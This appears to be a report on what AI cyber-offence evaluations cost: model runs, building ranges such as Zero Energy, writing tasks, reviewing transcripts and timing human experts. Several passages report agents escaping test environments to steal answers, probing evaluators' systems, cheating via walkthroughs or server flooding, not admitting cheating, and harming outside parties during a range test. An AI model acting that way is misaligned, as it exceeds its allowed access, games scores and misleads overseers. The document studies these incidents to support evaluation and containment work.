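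Longer tasks would change the total more than any of the factors above. At AISI's average of $10 a run, the same 1,120 runs would cost $11,200. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks outside cybersecurity, gives an idea of what long tasks cost at frontier prices. One pass through the full set costs about $285 with the cheapest model, Hunyuan hy4, and about $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. Hunyuan hy4 cost $3.71 per task, which implies about 77 tasks, so Astra cost roughly $400 per task. At that price, testing one model ten times on 14 tasks would cost about $56,000, compared with about $560 under the StealthBench assumptions above.

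### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best-documented large bill for testing agents comes from outside cybersecurity. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares agents by accuracy and cost on nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs with nine models, or about $1.84 per run. That total is 116 times StealthBench's, because the leaderboard had 28 times as many runs and each cost about four times as much.

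The $40,000 covers a single attempt at each combination of task, model and scaffold. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts at each would cost about $320,000, which is the original cost multiplied by eight. The argument for repeating is that one attempt is little evidence of reliability. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row.

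*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later used the leaderboard's records to add up about $46,000 in API fees for 242 evaluations, each of them one agent's pass through one whole benchmark. The paper used the leaderboard's own runs, including some from after the first estimate, so it confirms the accounting but not what repeating the work would cost. Hugging Face nonetheless calls it an independent reproduction. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 runs and 54 models in a later version of the data. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing, which the paper attributes to the expense of testing agents.

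Costs also vary widely around the average. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and reached 40% accuracy, while another cost $171 and reached 42%. One run of GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829.

The leaderboard is useful to cyber evaluators mainly because it shows that a broad comparison can cost tens of thousands of dollars even when the average run costs less than $2, and that the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Both points apply regardless of the subject of the tasks.

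It doesn't show what a cyber run would cost, because none of its tasks involves attacking a network and its average can't be used to estimate the cost of an attack that takes 15 hours. The case for eight repeats is also different in cybersecurity. A customer-service agent has to succeed nearly every time, but an attacker who can try again may need to succeed only once. The number of repeats a cyber evaluator needs therefore depends on how rare a success can be and still matter.

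### What the totals leave out

Kassianik and colleagues are unusually clear about which costs they left out. They excluded Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), storage, analysts' time and the infrastructure for Splunk, which stores and searches the logs. They also priced the agents' command-line and Python use at zero.

For small tasks, the missing machine costs are probably modest. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents 500 times with a two-hour limit, for a total of at most 1,000 hours. Each agent needed a container, an Android emulator and often backend services. If one such environment costs 50 cents an hour, an assumed but plausible price, the environments would cost up to $500 in total. *Discovery or Memorization?* allows 528 hours, which at the same rate would add $264 to a maximum bill of $7,920.

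Machine costs matter more for ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. Running a hypothetical network of 20 machines for that long, at 50 cents an hour each, would add $154 to the $168 of model use, nearly doubling the bill.

Sometimes another organisation provides the infrastructure. Hack The Box supplied the target machines, the game network and the scoring for Balassone and colleagues, who only had to run two virtual machines themselves. Hack The Box closed that service in June 2025, so anyone repeating the study will have to find or build a replacement.

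Isolation also needs to be good enough to contain the agent. In one AISI evaluation, a set-up error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code it had written on an outside service. AISI reports that this triggered a security alert but did no damage, and that it has since tightened its systems. Dawson and Wood recount a more serious case at OpenAI, in which two of the company's models escaped from a test environment during a cyber benchmark and broke into Hugging Face's production systems over the internet to steal the answers. An evaluator who wants to prevent this needs security engineers, and none of the totals in the table includes their pay.

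The cost of failed attempts to get a test working is also easy to overlook. StealthBench's total covers the 771 usable runs. Dawson and Wood also tried Claude Opus 5, which refused every task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did nothing in 87% of its runs. Their first 70 runs with Sol went through a reseller whose content filter interfered, and the model never used a tool in 50 of them. Runs like these use few tokens, but someone has to notice the problem, find the cause and start again.

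### The labour of reading transcripts

Staff time is probably the largest omission, and checking transcripts for cheating can take up much of it.

CAISI found several examples when it searched its old logs. Cybench's puzzles come from real competitions, and competitors often post solutions online afterwards. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded such a walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted the result. CAISI identified three such solutions by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3, and staff checked each by hand. Agents also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

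This kind of cheating was rare on Cybench. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. The figure was 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to exploit a particular known flaw. Some agents instead flooded the server until it stopped responding, which the scorer counted as a success.

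Finding rare cheating by hand requires reading many transcripts. If 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, someone who reads 100 chosen at random has about a 74% chance of seeing no cases. They would have to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour.

This reading can easily cost more than the runs. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each StealthBench transcript and charges $50 an hour, a low rate for a security specialist. Reading all 771 would take about 128 hours and cost about $6,400, more than 18 times the published total. Reading one in ten would still cost nearly twice that total.

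Asking the model whether it cheated would be much cheaper, but it doesn't work well. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating attempts and described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, a panel of three language models does the first reading of each transcript. Each model also receives the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. It reports any cheating it finds, with the numbers of the messages where it occurred and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the confidence scores and counts a detection if the average is at least 5.

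People still have to write the list and improve it. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, checked their findings by hand and used the mistakes to refine the instructions. The reviewers often flagged legitimate CTF solutions as cheating until CAISI gave them the intended solutions.

StealthBench's automated judging cost about 8 cents per transcript for three verdicts, which gives an idea of what the automated part of checking for cheating costs, although its judges looked for lapses in stealth instead. The judges agreed unanimously on 677 of 770 transcripts, but that doesn't prove they were right, and Dawson and Wood leave checking by human experts to future work. Having a person review just the 93 transcripts where the judges disagreed, at ten minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost $775, more than twice the study's total reported spending.

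## Records of writing tasks and building ranges

The cost totals in published studies leave out the work of writing the tasks or building the network. Evaluators publish much less about that work than about what they spend on models. The public record is mostly two bounty schemes, a few build times and an experiment in which models wrote the tasks.

### What a task author does

The task writer first chooses a weakness, which should be hard for current models to exploit and relevant to the attacks that worry the evaluator. For one task in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) took WordPress, the popular website software, and deleted the code that stops one of its administrative functions from reading files outside a permitted folder.

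The task writer must next prepare the target, a working application that contains the flaw and enough ordinary features that finding it takes some effort. In the WordPress task, the agent must get into the administrative area, find the altered function and then try file paths that lead out of the folder.

The author also writes a reference solution to prove that the task can be solved, but mistakes in the instructions can still mislead the agent. In some runs of a 2026 range test, wrong instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that the intended route works.

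A scorer is simple to write if the agent only has to submit a flag, but takes more work if the agent has to show a real effect. For flaws that let an attacker read a database, Liu and colleagues hide a random string in the database and check whether the agent's exploit can retrieve it. They then compare the page the agent attacked with the page in the reference solution, because one application may have several flaws of the same type. On their ranges, they put marker files on each machine, some in a folder that only the administrator can open, to tell partial from full control.

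The task author then looks for shortcuts. An early METR call for tasks asked for ones where success or failure reflects ability rather than a bug, a loophole or an unexpected difficulty. This is hard to guarantee in advance because the agents being tested may be better than the author at finding loopholes. CAISI found some loopholes in its benchmarks only when it searched old transcripts.

Finally, the author has to keep the task private, or models may learn the answer in training or look it up during a run. Irregular builds its scenarios from scratch, without borrowing from published puzzles, and doesn't release them. Outsiders can't check or reuse the tasks, so the next evaluator has to pay for the same work again.

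Using real software flaws adds a further delay. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes 18 flaws that were not publicly known. The researchers reported these to the software's developers before using them, and in some cases waited for a fix.

METR's *Task Development Guide* has separate stages for ideas, specification, implementation, quality assurance and documentation. Only implementation is mainly programming, which helps explain why a task that looks like an afternoon's coding can take weeks to develop.

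### What evaluators have offered to pay

Under AISI's *evals bounty*, which ran in the winter of 2024–25, outside authors submitted designs and AISI invited the best to build theirs. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. That works out to 30 to 75 hours of work per task if the lower rate goes with the lower payment and the higher rate with the higher payment.

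METR's bounty instead offered $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task, however long the author took to write it. Its earlier call asked for tasks of more than two hours and ideally some of more than 20, which at this rate would pay more than $600 and $6,000 respectively. The scheme rewarded authors who could find long tasks that were quick to build. METR has since paused it indefinitely.

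At AISI's rates, a suite of 100 tasks would cost £300,000 to £1.5 million to write. Even the lower figure, $390,000 at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, would cover the inference to test 39 models with ten $10 runs per task.

That comparison probably overstates the cost of ordinary CTFs, which can be much smaller than the tasks AISI wanted. But the bounties don't cover the work people put into rejected tasks, or the time the evaluator's own staff spend judging designs and testing the results. AISI has also hired for this work directly, advertising for a *Cybersecurity Engineer* to design ranges, CTF-style tasks and the infrastructure to run them.

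### Tasks that models write

*SecProbe*, the cheap alternative, generated 353 tasks at about $0.64 each in model use, or about $226 in total. The estimated cost of running them once, on nine models with two scaffolds, is $5,000, or 22 times as much.

Five agents write the tasks together. One researches a class of weakness, one designs an application around it, one plans the exploits that will serve as tests, one writes the code and one reviews the result. All five use GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model. The agent being tested receives the flawed program and must find and fix the flaws without breaking anything else.

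The reviewing agent gives advice, but an ordinary program with fixed rules decides whether to accept the task. The secure version must get full marks. The flawed version must work properly for normal users but score between 15 and 75 out of 100. The tests must also catch a set of deliberately weakened versions of the secure program. If a task fails, the agents get up to ten rounds to fix it before the system discards it.

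The tasks are hard enough to be useful. Although a cheap model wrote them, the best combination of model and scaffold fully repaired only 28%. Planting several flaws is easier than finding and fixing them all without hints about their location. The system can also adjust the difficulty. It produced 30 applications in easy, medium and hard versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 44% on the easy versions to 13% on the hard ones.

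*SecProbe* also reduces running costs by generating tasks where the existing ones give too little information about the models. It reached its target precision with 244 tasks, while generating all the tasks at once took 346. Each task costs about $14 to run on all 18 combinations, so needing 102 fewer tasks saves about $1,400, over six times the cost of generating the whole set.

The $0.64 per task doesn't cover expert review. Experts accepted 92% of the tasks they examined. If the rest of the set is similar, about 28 of the 353 tasks are unsuitable. Assuming each review takes an hour and costs $50, reviewing all 353 to find them would cost about $17,650, or 78 times the model bill for generating the tasks. Experts also examined 100 repairs that had passed the automatic tests and judged eight of them incomplete.

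*SecProbe* also doesn't report expert completion times, so its results can't be converted into a time horizon. Its programs are small, with a median of about 1,000 lines. Experts gave realism their lowest average rating, though it was still 4.1 out of 5.

The agent reads and repairs source code, and the biggest gap in the tasks is that it never has to break into a running machine or move through a network. A successful repair shows that a model can recognise a flaw, which an attacker also needs to do, but it reveals little about the rest of an attack. The method works because a computer can rebuild and retest a small program in minutes. A network of Windows machines takes longer to check, and many of its faults lie in the connections between the machines.

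### From puzzles to networks

AISI started by adapting public CTFs. It moved to custom ranges because CTFs are unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

Range builders have to design accounts, permissions and connections between machines as well as weaknesses. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes one method, which starts with studying a real incident and extracting the attacker's decisions. Irregular turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes with the conditions for each step, and then builds a new network on which those routes exist. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, or meeting recordings from which it has to extract a password.

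Irregular lists high design complexity as a drawback of its full-scale scenarios. Every extra route needs its own testing, and a change to one machine can break a route that passes through it or open a new one.

Evaluators can also buy ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom ones and managed hosting, but the company doesn't publish a price list. Several customers share the cost of building a ready-made range. SpecterOps says its scenarios have known completion paths, which makes them easier to score than a network with no planned route.

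Ranges for training people give some idea of how long a range takes to build. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports that a team built the networks for Cyber Fortress 2025, an exercise in defending a power grid, in less than three months. The networks could support more than 200 participants at once. AWS is promoting its own service and credits its ready-made designs for the speed. Flaws in a range also matter less in an exercise for people than in an AI evaluation, since the organisers can step in if a participant finds an unintended route.

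### Zero Energy

The best-documented case is Zero Energy, a range that AISI took five months to build, with help from SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. It is the hardest range AISI has built since Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026.

The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research use. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across Windows computers. Each forest is an installation with its own administrators, so breaking into one shouldn't give an attacker control of the others. The defences include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, endpoint protection (software that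 looks for attacks on each machine) and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine that can reach the network, but it has no network account. It is told to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account and gets no hints. A password hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. An attacker with this hash can gain administrative control of the research systems.

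Leaving out a planted route makes a range harder to finish building. An ordinary range is ready when its intended route works, which the builders can check by following it. The builders of Zero Energy had to remove every easy route, including ones they hadn't thought of, and no test can prove that they succeeded. This is presumably why securing the network was a separate part of the job and an outside review was worth having.

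The models solved it at the first attempt.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | none |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median model cost | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Constantin reports that its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra would also have had 12 runs, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A fault late in a 42-hour run can waste nearly two days and several hundred dollars.

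The set-up error that gave the models extra access was in the router, which let the agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and domain controllers (the servers that manage Windows accounts) without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs are therefore weak evidence about whether the models can get past the outer defences, but better evidence about the inner ones, which the agents still had to beat. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the error didn't make the range easy for every model.

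Other gaps came from the way AISI hosted the range. It turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well with nested virtualisation, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026. The network had no cloud services, although most organisations use them, and nobody responded to alerts.

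### Construction labour against inference

Neither Zorz nor Constantin reports a team size or a budget for Zero Energy. Suppose that four people worked on it full time and that each cost $150,000 a year, including overheads. Both numbers are assumptions. Using the medians as averages, the comparison is:

```
labour     = 4 people × 5/12 year × $150,000   = $250,000
inference  = 12 × $168 + 11 × $429             ≈ $6,700
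```

On these assumptions, construction cost about 37 times as much as the successful runs. The inference figure leaves out the interrupted run and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, but construction would probably still have cost far more with them included. Even if only one person had built the range, the labour would have cost $62,500, about nine times as much as the inference.

The assumed salary isn't high compared with AISI's bounty rates. At those rates, five months of full-time work (about 800 hours) would cost £80,000 to £160,000 per person.

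An evaluator using an existing test can save money by running fewer repeats or setting a lower token cap. For a new range like Zero Energy, halving the number of runs would save only about $3,400 out of more than $250,000, and would make the results less certain. An evaluator that has paid for a new range should therefore usually run plenty of repeats.

### When models solve a range too soon

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". With the assumed $250,000 and an average of about $3,350 in inference per model, the cost of each useful test depends heavily on how long a range holds:

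| Models tested before saturation | Construction per model | Construction and inference per model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $83,300 | $86,700 |
| 10 | $25,000 | $28,400 |
| 30 | $8,300 | $11,700 |
| 75 | $3,300 | $6,700 |

Zero Energy has tested three models so far. Construction would fall to the level of inference only after about 75.

Models also improve while the builders work. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a five-month build takes slightly longer than one doubling, so a range loses more than half its safety margin before anyone uses it. If the margin is the length of the range divided by the longest task that models can complete when design begins, then:

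```
useful life = doubling time × log2(margin) − build time
```

For a five-month build, the 4.7-month rate and the faster 2.9-month rate suggested by AISI's 50-million-token tests give very different lifetimes:

| Margin when design begins | Useful life, doubling every 4.7 months | Useful life, doubling every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 8 times | 9.1 months | 3.7 months |
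| 16 times | 13.8 months | 6.6 months |

This treats difficulty as length alone, which is too simple for a network whose main obstacle is good security, but it shows why build time matters so much. If the builders finished in three months, every figure in the last two columns would rise by two months, with no loss of difficulty.

It is also hard to know in advance how far a range exceeds the models' abilities. For an ordinary range, builders can time an expert on the planned route to help estimate this. Zero Energy had no planned route, so its builders had to guess.

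Smaller tests can lose their value just as quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reran CTFs from an earlier study by RAND, a US research nonprofit, in which people had struggled even with chatbots. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each CTF in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND staff concluded that CTFs may be approaching saturation.

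A range that models solve immediately can still be worth its price, though it is less useful for later evaluations. AISI said the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", and $250,000 is a modest sum for evidence on such an important question.

AISI can recover some of that loss. It expects to test other developers' frontier models on the range, and the range may remain hard for weaker open-weight models for some time. It could also correct the router, install newer security updates and find a way to host Credential Guard. These changes would keep most of the original work, but each would need testing, and scores from the two versions wouldn't be directly comparable.

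### Sharing the work: AgentCyberRange

Evaluators can also lower the construction cost per result by sharing a range. Liu and colleagues have released eight ranges with 156 internal machines, along with 15 web applications that contain 110 flaws. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped build the benchmark. Anyone can download it and CAGE, the software that runs it.

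CAGE handles much of the set-up that each evaluator would otherwise have to repeat. It launches the agents and networks, records token use and transcripts, resets the targets between runs and checks the results. To test a new agent, an evaluator has to write an adapter that translates CAGE's instructions into the agent's commands, and prepare a container image for the agent.

The design also makes large networks fairly cheap to build. Only 43 of the 156 machines lie on an attack path, and the other 113 are decoys, which need no planted flaw or reference solution. But decoys give the agent more to search, and Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. Decoys therefore make each run longer, which moves part of the expense from construction to inference.

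The ranges were still hard enough to distinguish between models when Liu and colleagues tested six systems. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the range tasks, or 46.3% with detailed hints. Liu and colleagues stopped each run after 500 steps or two hours, and they say higher limits might raise the scores. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours on Zero Energy.

AgentCyberRange can't replace a range like Zero Energy because it doesn't cover attacks on Windows domains. It also leaves out cloud accounts, phishing and attacks through software suppliers. Its machines are containers, which share their host computer's operating-system core, so one server can hold many of them. A Windows domain generally needs full virtual machines, which use more memory and take longer to copy. The hardware savings are therefore largest for networks that are least like a corporate Windows network.

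Developers may train models on published tasks and ranges, deliberately or not, and an agent with internet access may find published material during a run, as GPT-5 did with a Cybench walkthrough. A public range spreads its construction cost over more evaluators, but it may therefore stay informative for less time. Evaluators could reduce this risk by keeping the public software and adding private networks of their own, but they would then have to pay for the networks.

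### Hosting and containment

After building a range, evaluators also have to host copies of it. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs at the median of 15.4 hours would take about 185 hours, but those four days contain only 96, so AISI must have run more than one copy at once for at least part of the test. The 23 successful runs by the two Astra models took about 650 hours in total. Hosting them would have cost about $6,500, on the earlier assumption of 20 machines at 50 cents an hour each.

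Every run also needs a clean copy of the target. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, which reduced the time and cost of its run. If evaluators don't notice this, they will credit the second model with the first one's work.

Containment now costs more too. In July 2026, during one of AISI's range tests, agents took harmful actions against real people and organisations that were not part of the task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its general security monitoring detected the problem only afterwards. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

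AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. Engineers have to build and maintain both. An evaluator could instead cut off internet access completely, but it would then have to supply the tools and documentation itself, and an agent that lacked something useful might score lower than a real attacker would.

Live monitoring by people is expensive because the runs continue overnight. If one person watches four ranges at a time for $50 an hour, covering 650 hours of runs would cost about $8,100, more than the inference. Automated monitoring would be cheaper, but someone still has to be available when it raises an alarm.

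### Ranges with active defenders

Zero Energy had software that could block known attacks, but no security team to investigate alerts or shut out an intruder. Adding such a team would make the range harder and more realistic. Sperisen and colleagues argue that useful tests will probably need active defenders, and that such tests are "significantly more complex and expensive to construct".

Part of that expense also recurs, because evaluators have to pay human defenders for their time in every run. Two analysts at $50 an hour, on duty throughout GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, would have cost about $18,500, compared with about $2,000 for the model. Runs, otherwise the cheapest part of the evaluation to repeat, would become one of the most expensive, and evaluators would again have to limit repeats to save money.

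Sperisen and colleagues point out that the results would also depend on how good the defenders were. A model that beats a tired or inexperienced team may fail against a better one. To measure this, an evaluator would have to repeat the runs with defenders of different skill, and testing three skill levels would turn 12 runs into 36.

Agents can do some of this work. In some of the ranges that Liu and colleagues built, a simulated defender watches for signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins or noisy network scans, and responds to them. The evaluator then pays for more inference instead of wages. But upgrading the defending model makes the range harder, so new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, and a commercial provider may withdraw the old model. An evaluator that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy, so the model can't be withdrawn.

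## Timed studies of human experts

Paying human defenders would add wages to every run. Most evaluators already pay experts at an earlier stage to make timed attempts at the tasks. On long tasks, these human baselines can cost far more than the model runs.

### Taking a baseline

The evaluator first has to find people with the right specialism. A professional website tester may make no progress on a cryptography puzzle, but that failure shows little about how hard the puzzle is for a cryptographer. *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a recruitment notice from the Australian nonprofit Lyptus Research, therefore offered professionals tasks that matched their skills, from reverse engineering to memory-safety bugs.

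The experts then get the agent's task, instructions and tools. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), professionals worked on a mixed set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. It paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than other people.

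Completion times reflect more than a task's difficulty. METR staff watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead matters less on long tasks, where failed attempts are the bigger problem.

METR got usable times from 286 of about 460 attempts, or 62%. The success rate was probably higher, because METR excluded attempts at tasks it left out of the study as well as attempts that failed or broke the rules. For each task, it took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight than an ordinary average to the few people who take very long. If nobody succeeded, staff estimated the time.

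Leaving out failed attempts makes a task look shorter than it is. Suppose six experts try a task. Three finish, in 6, 8 and 10 hours, and the other three give up after 12 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 7.8 hours, although half the experts needed more than 12. The evaluator could instead record each failure as "more than 12 hours" and estimate the typical time from all six attempts, which would give a figure above 10 hours.

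METR didn't count the failures because many seemed to come from problems that a model doesn't have, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong background. The payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, but its experts' own 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, which METR considers artificially low. METR is less confident in its times for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeeded, and expects those times to be underestimates.

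### The price of one baseline

The cost of timing experts on one task is:

```
cost            = task hours × attempts needed × hourly rate
                  + recruitment and checking
attempts needed = successes wanted / success rate
```

For example, if half of all attempts at a 12-hour task succeed, an evaluator who wants three successes will need about six attempts. If every attempt lasts the full 12 hours and experts charge an assumed $150 an hour, they will cost 12 × 6 × $150 = $10,800. An expert who drops out after two hours costs only $300, but the evaluator then has to find a replacement.

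Recruiting the experts and checking their recordings add to the cost. If staff spend five hours finding and briefing each expert, and review the 72 hours of recordings at four times normal speed, they will work 48 hours in total. At $50 an hour, this adds $2,400, bringing the total cost to $13,200.

Three successes give only a rough estimate of how long a task takes experts. If experts typically differ by a factor of two on the same task, the geometric mean of three times has a standard error of a factor of about 1.5. Reducing this to about 1.2 would take 12 successes and $43,200 in pay. Random errors like these partly cancel out across a suite, so an evaluator usually gains more by timing more tasks than by timing more people on each task.

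The hourly rate makes a large difference too. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), which compares an agent with people on CTFs, prices human time at €45 ($48.54) an hour. Lyptus Research advertised up to $100 an hour. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid each participant a flat $2,000 for at least ten hours of requested work, or no more than $200 an hour. But when they compared the cost of people and agents, they used about $60 an hour, which is the average salary of a US penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission) divided by the hours in a full working year.

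| Rate for an expert hour | Basis | Six 12-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $48.54 | Assumed in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* | $3,500 |
| $60 | Average US salary, used by Lin and colleagues | $4,300 |
| $100 | Top rate advertised by Lyptus Research | $7,200 |
| $200 | Most that Lin and colleagues' participants earned per hour | $14,400 |

Salaries are a poor guide to the cost of a baseline, because they leave out overheads and because specialists will probably want more than their usual hourly pay to give up a weekend for a one-off job.

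### Few timings for the longest tasks

AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite, and timings are scarcest for the six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI also warns that other experts might have been faster or slower.

Full baselines for all six tasks would cost about $54,000, assuming six attempts at each task, an average of ten hours per attempt, and pay of $150 an hour. A government institute could probably afford that, but it may have more trouble finding enough people with the right specialism who can spare a couple of days.

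Errors on these tasks could distort the trend. If every human time in the suite were half its true value, all the time horizons would be half as long as they should be, but they would still double at the same rate. If only the long tasks' times were too low, the newest models' horizons would be too short, while the older models' would be about right. AISI's February 2026 estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months amounts to three doublings in about 14 months. If underestimated times had hidden a fourth doubling in that period, the true rate would be one every 3.5 months.

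AISI tested the trend by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model drives the result. The test can't reveal errors in the human times, because every model's horizon is based on the same human times.

Timing a person can cost hundreds of times as much as running a model on the same task. Slashdot quotes AISI's account of a hard task in which GPT-5.5 had to build a disassembler to decode a program written in Rust. The model finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, for $1.73. An hour of an expert's time at $150 would cost as much as about 87 such runs. If the task takes an expert 12 hours, as the longest in the suite does, one human solution would cost $1,800, about a thousand times as much as the model's. This was only one success, and the average run in AISI's large-budget experiment cost about $10, but ten runs at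 that price would still cost less than an hour of an expert's time.

### A baseline on a small budget

Lyptus Research has published more about its spending than most evaluators. Its founder, Sean Peters, started with almost no expert timings. In June 2025 he relied heavily on AI to estimate how long tasks from five benchmarks would take a person, and found that the best models had a 50% time horizon of six minutes. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) lists these estimates among the study's limitations and announces a plan to pay a security expert for better ones.

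The follow-up study, published in spring 2026, used ten professionals. Peters paid for most of the work with two grants from donors on the funding site Manifund, and a later grant covered the overrun. He budgeted $3,000 to $4,000 for specialist contractors (Manifund, *evaluating model attack selection and offensive cyber horizons*). The final accounts list about $10,000 for expert participants, about the same for API credits, about $50,000 for salaries, and about $5,000 for infrastructure and other running costs (Manifund, *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*). Peters gives the total as roughly $70,000, although the items add up to about $75,000.

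The recruitment notice asked for at least 6 to 12 hours from each person, and 30 or more from those whose skills fitted best. People could also volunteer. At the top rate of $100 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100 hours, or ten hours from each of ten experts.

That is very little for a study with 291 tasks. A hundred hours is about 20 minutes per task. Even if all ten people had worked for 30 hours, some of them unpaid, the average would have been about an hour. The tasks that matter most for the newest models take several hours, so many of their human times are probably estimates. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, writes that the professionals "calibrated" the time estimates, which also suggests that they did not time every task.

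According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon in the study rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens per task to 10.5 hours with 10 million. The larger budget therefore raised the estimate by a factor of 3.4, more than twice the standard error from timing only three experts on a task.

The horizon grew from six minutes in the earlier result to 3.1 hours in Lyptus's, a factor of 31 in ten months at most. Peters's first study had found a doubling time of about five months, which would give a factor of four over that period. The follow-up found a similar doubling time, 5.7 months, for models released since 2024, so faster progress can't easily explain the gap. Most of the remaining factor of about eight probably comes from changes in the tasks, the human times and the way Lyptus ran the models. Horizons from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when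 the studies agree on how fast models are improving.

### Giving everyone the same number of hours

Evaluators can keep the cost predictable by giving people a fixed number of hours and measuring how far they get. Lin and colleagues, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, did this on a university's live computer-science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses. The researchers scored each valid finding by its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it. For the agents, they counted only the first ten hours of work.

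They tested two versions of their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 throughout and the other used a mix of models.

| | Cost per hour | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | People outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18.21 | $182 | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $59 | $590 | 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Human participants | up to $200 | $2,000 | 3 to 13 each | – |

Lin and colleagues highlight a cost of $18 an hour for an agent, compared with a professional's salary of $60 an hour. But the $18 version outscored only half the participants. The version that beat nine of them cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the salary. Ten hours of that version still cost less than a third of the fee one participant received.

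The model bill also leaves out supervision. A researcher watched the agents the whole time and could stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Each version of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, so if the two watchers cost $50 an hour each, supervising one version cost $1,600, more than the model bill for either version. An isolated range would need less supervision, since an agent's mistakes there can't disrupt other people's work.

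Paying the ten participants cost $20,000, compared with about $1,240 for the two ARTEMIS runs. Lin and colleagues say the sample was still too small for proper significance tests. The only person to outscore the better version of ARTEMIS had explored the network from outside before receiving the official machine, so part of that person's work was not timed.

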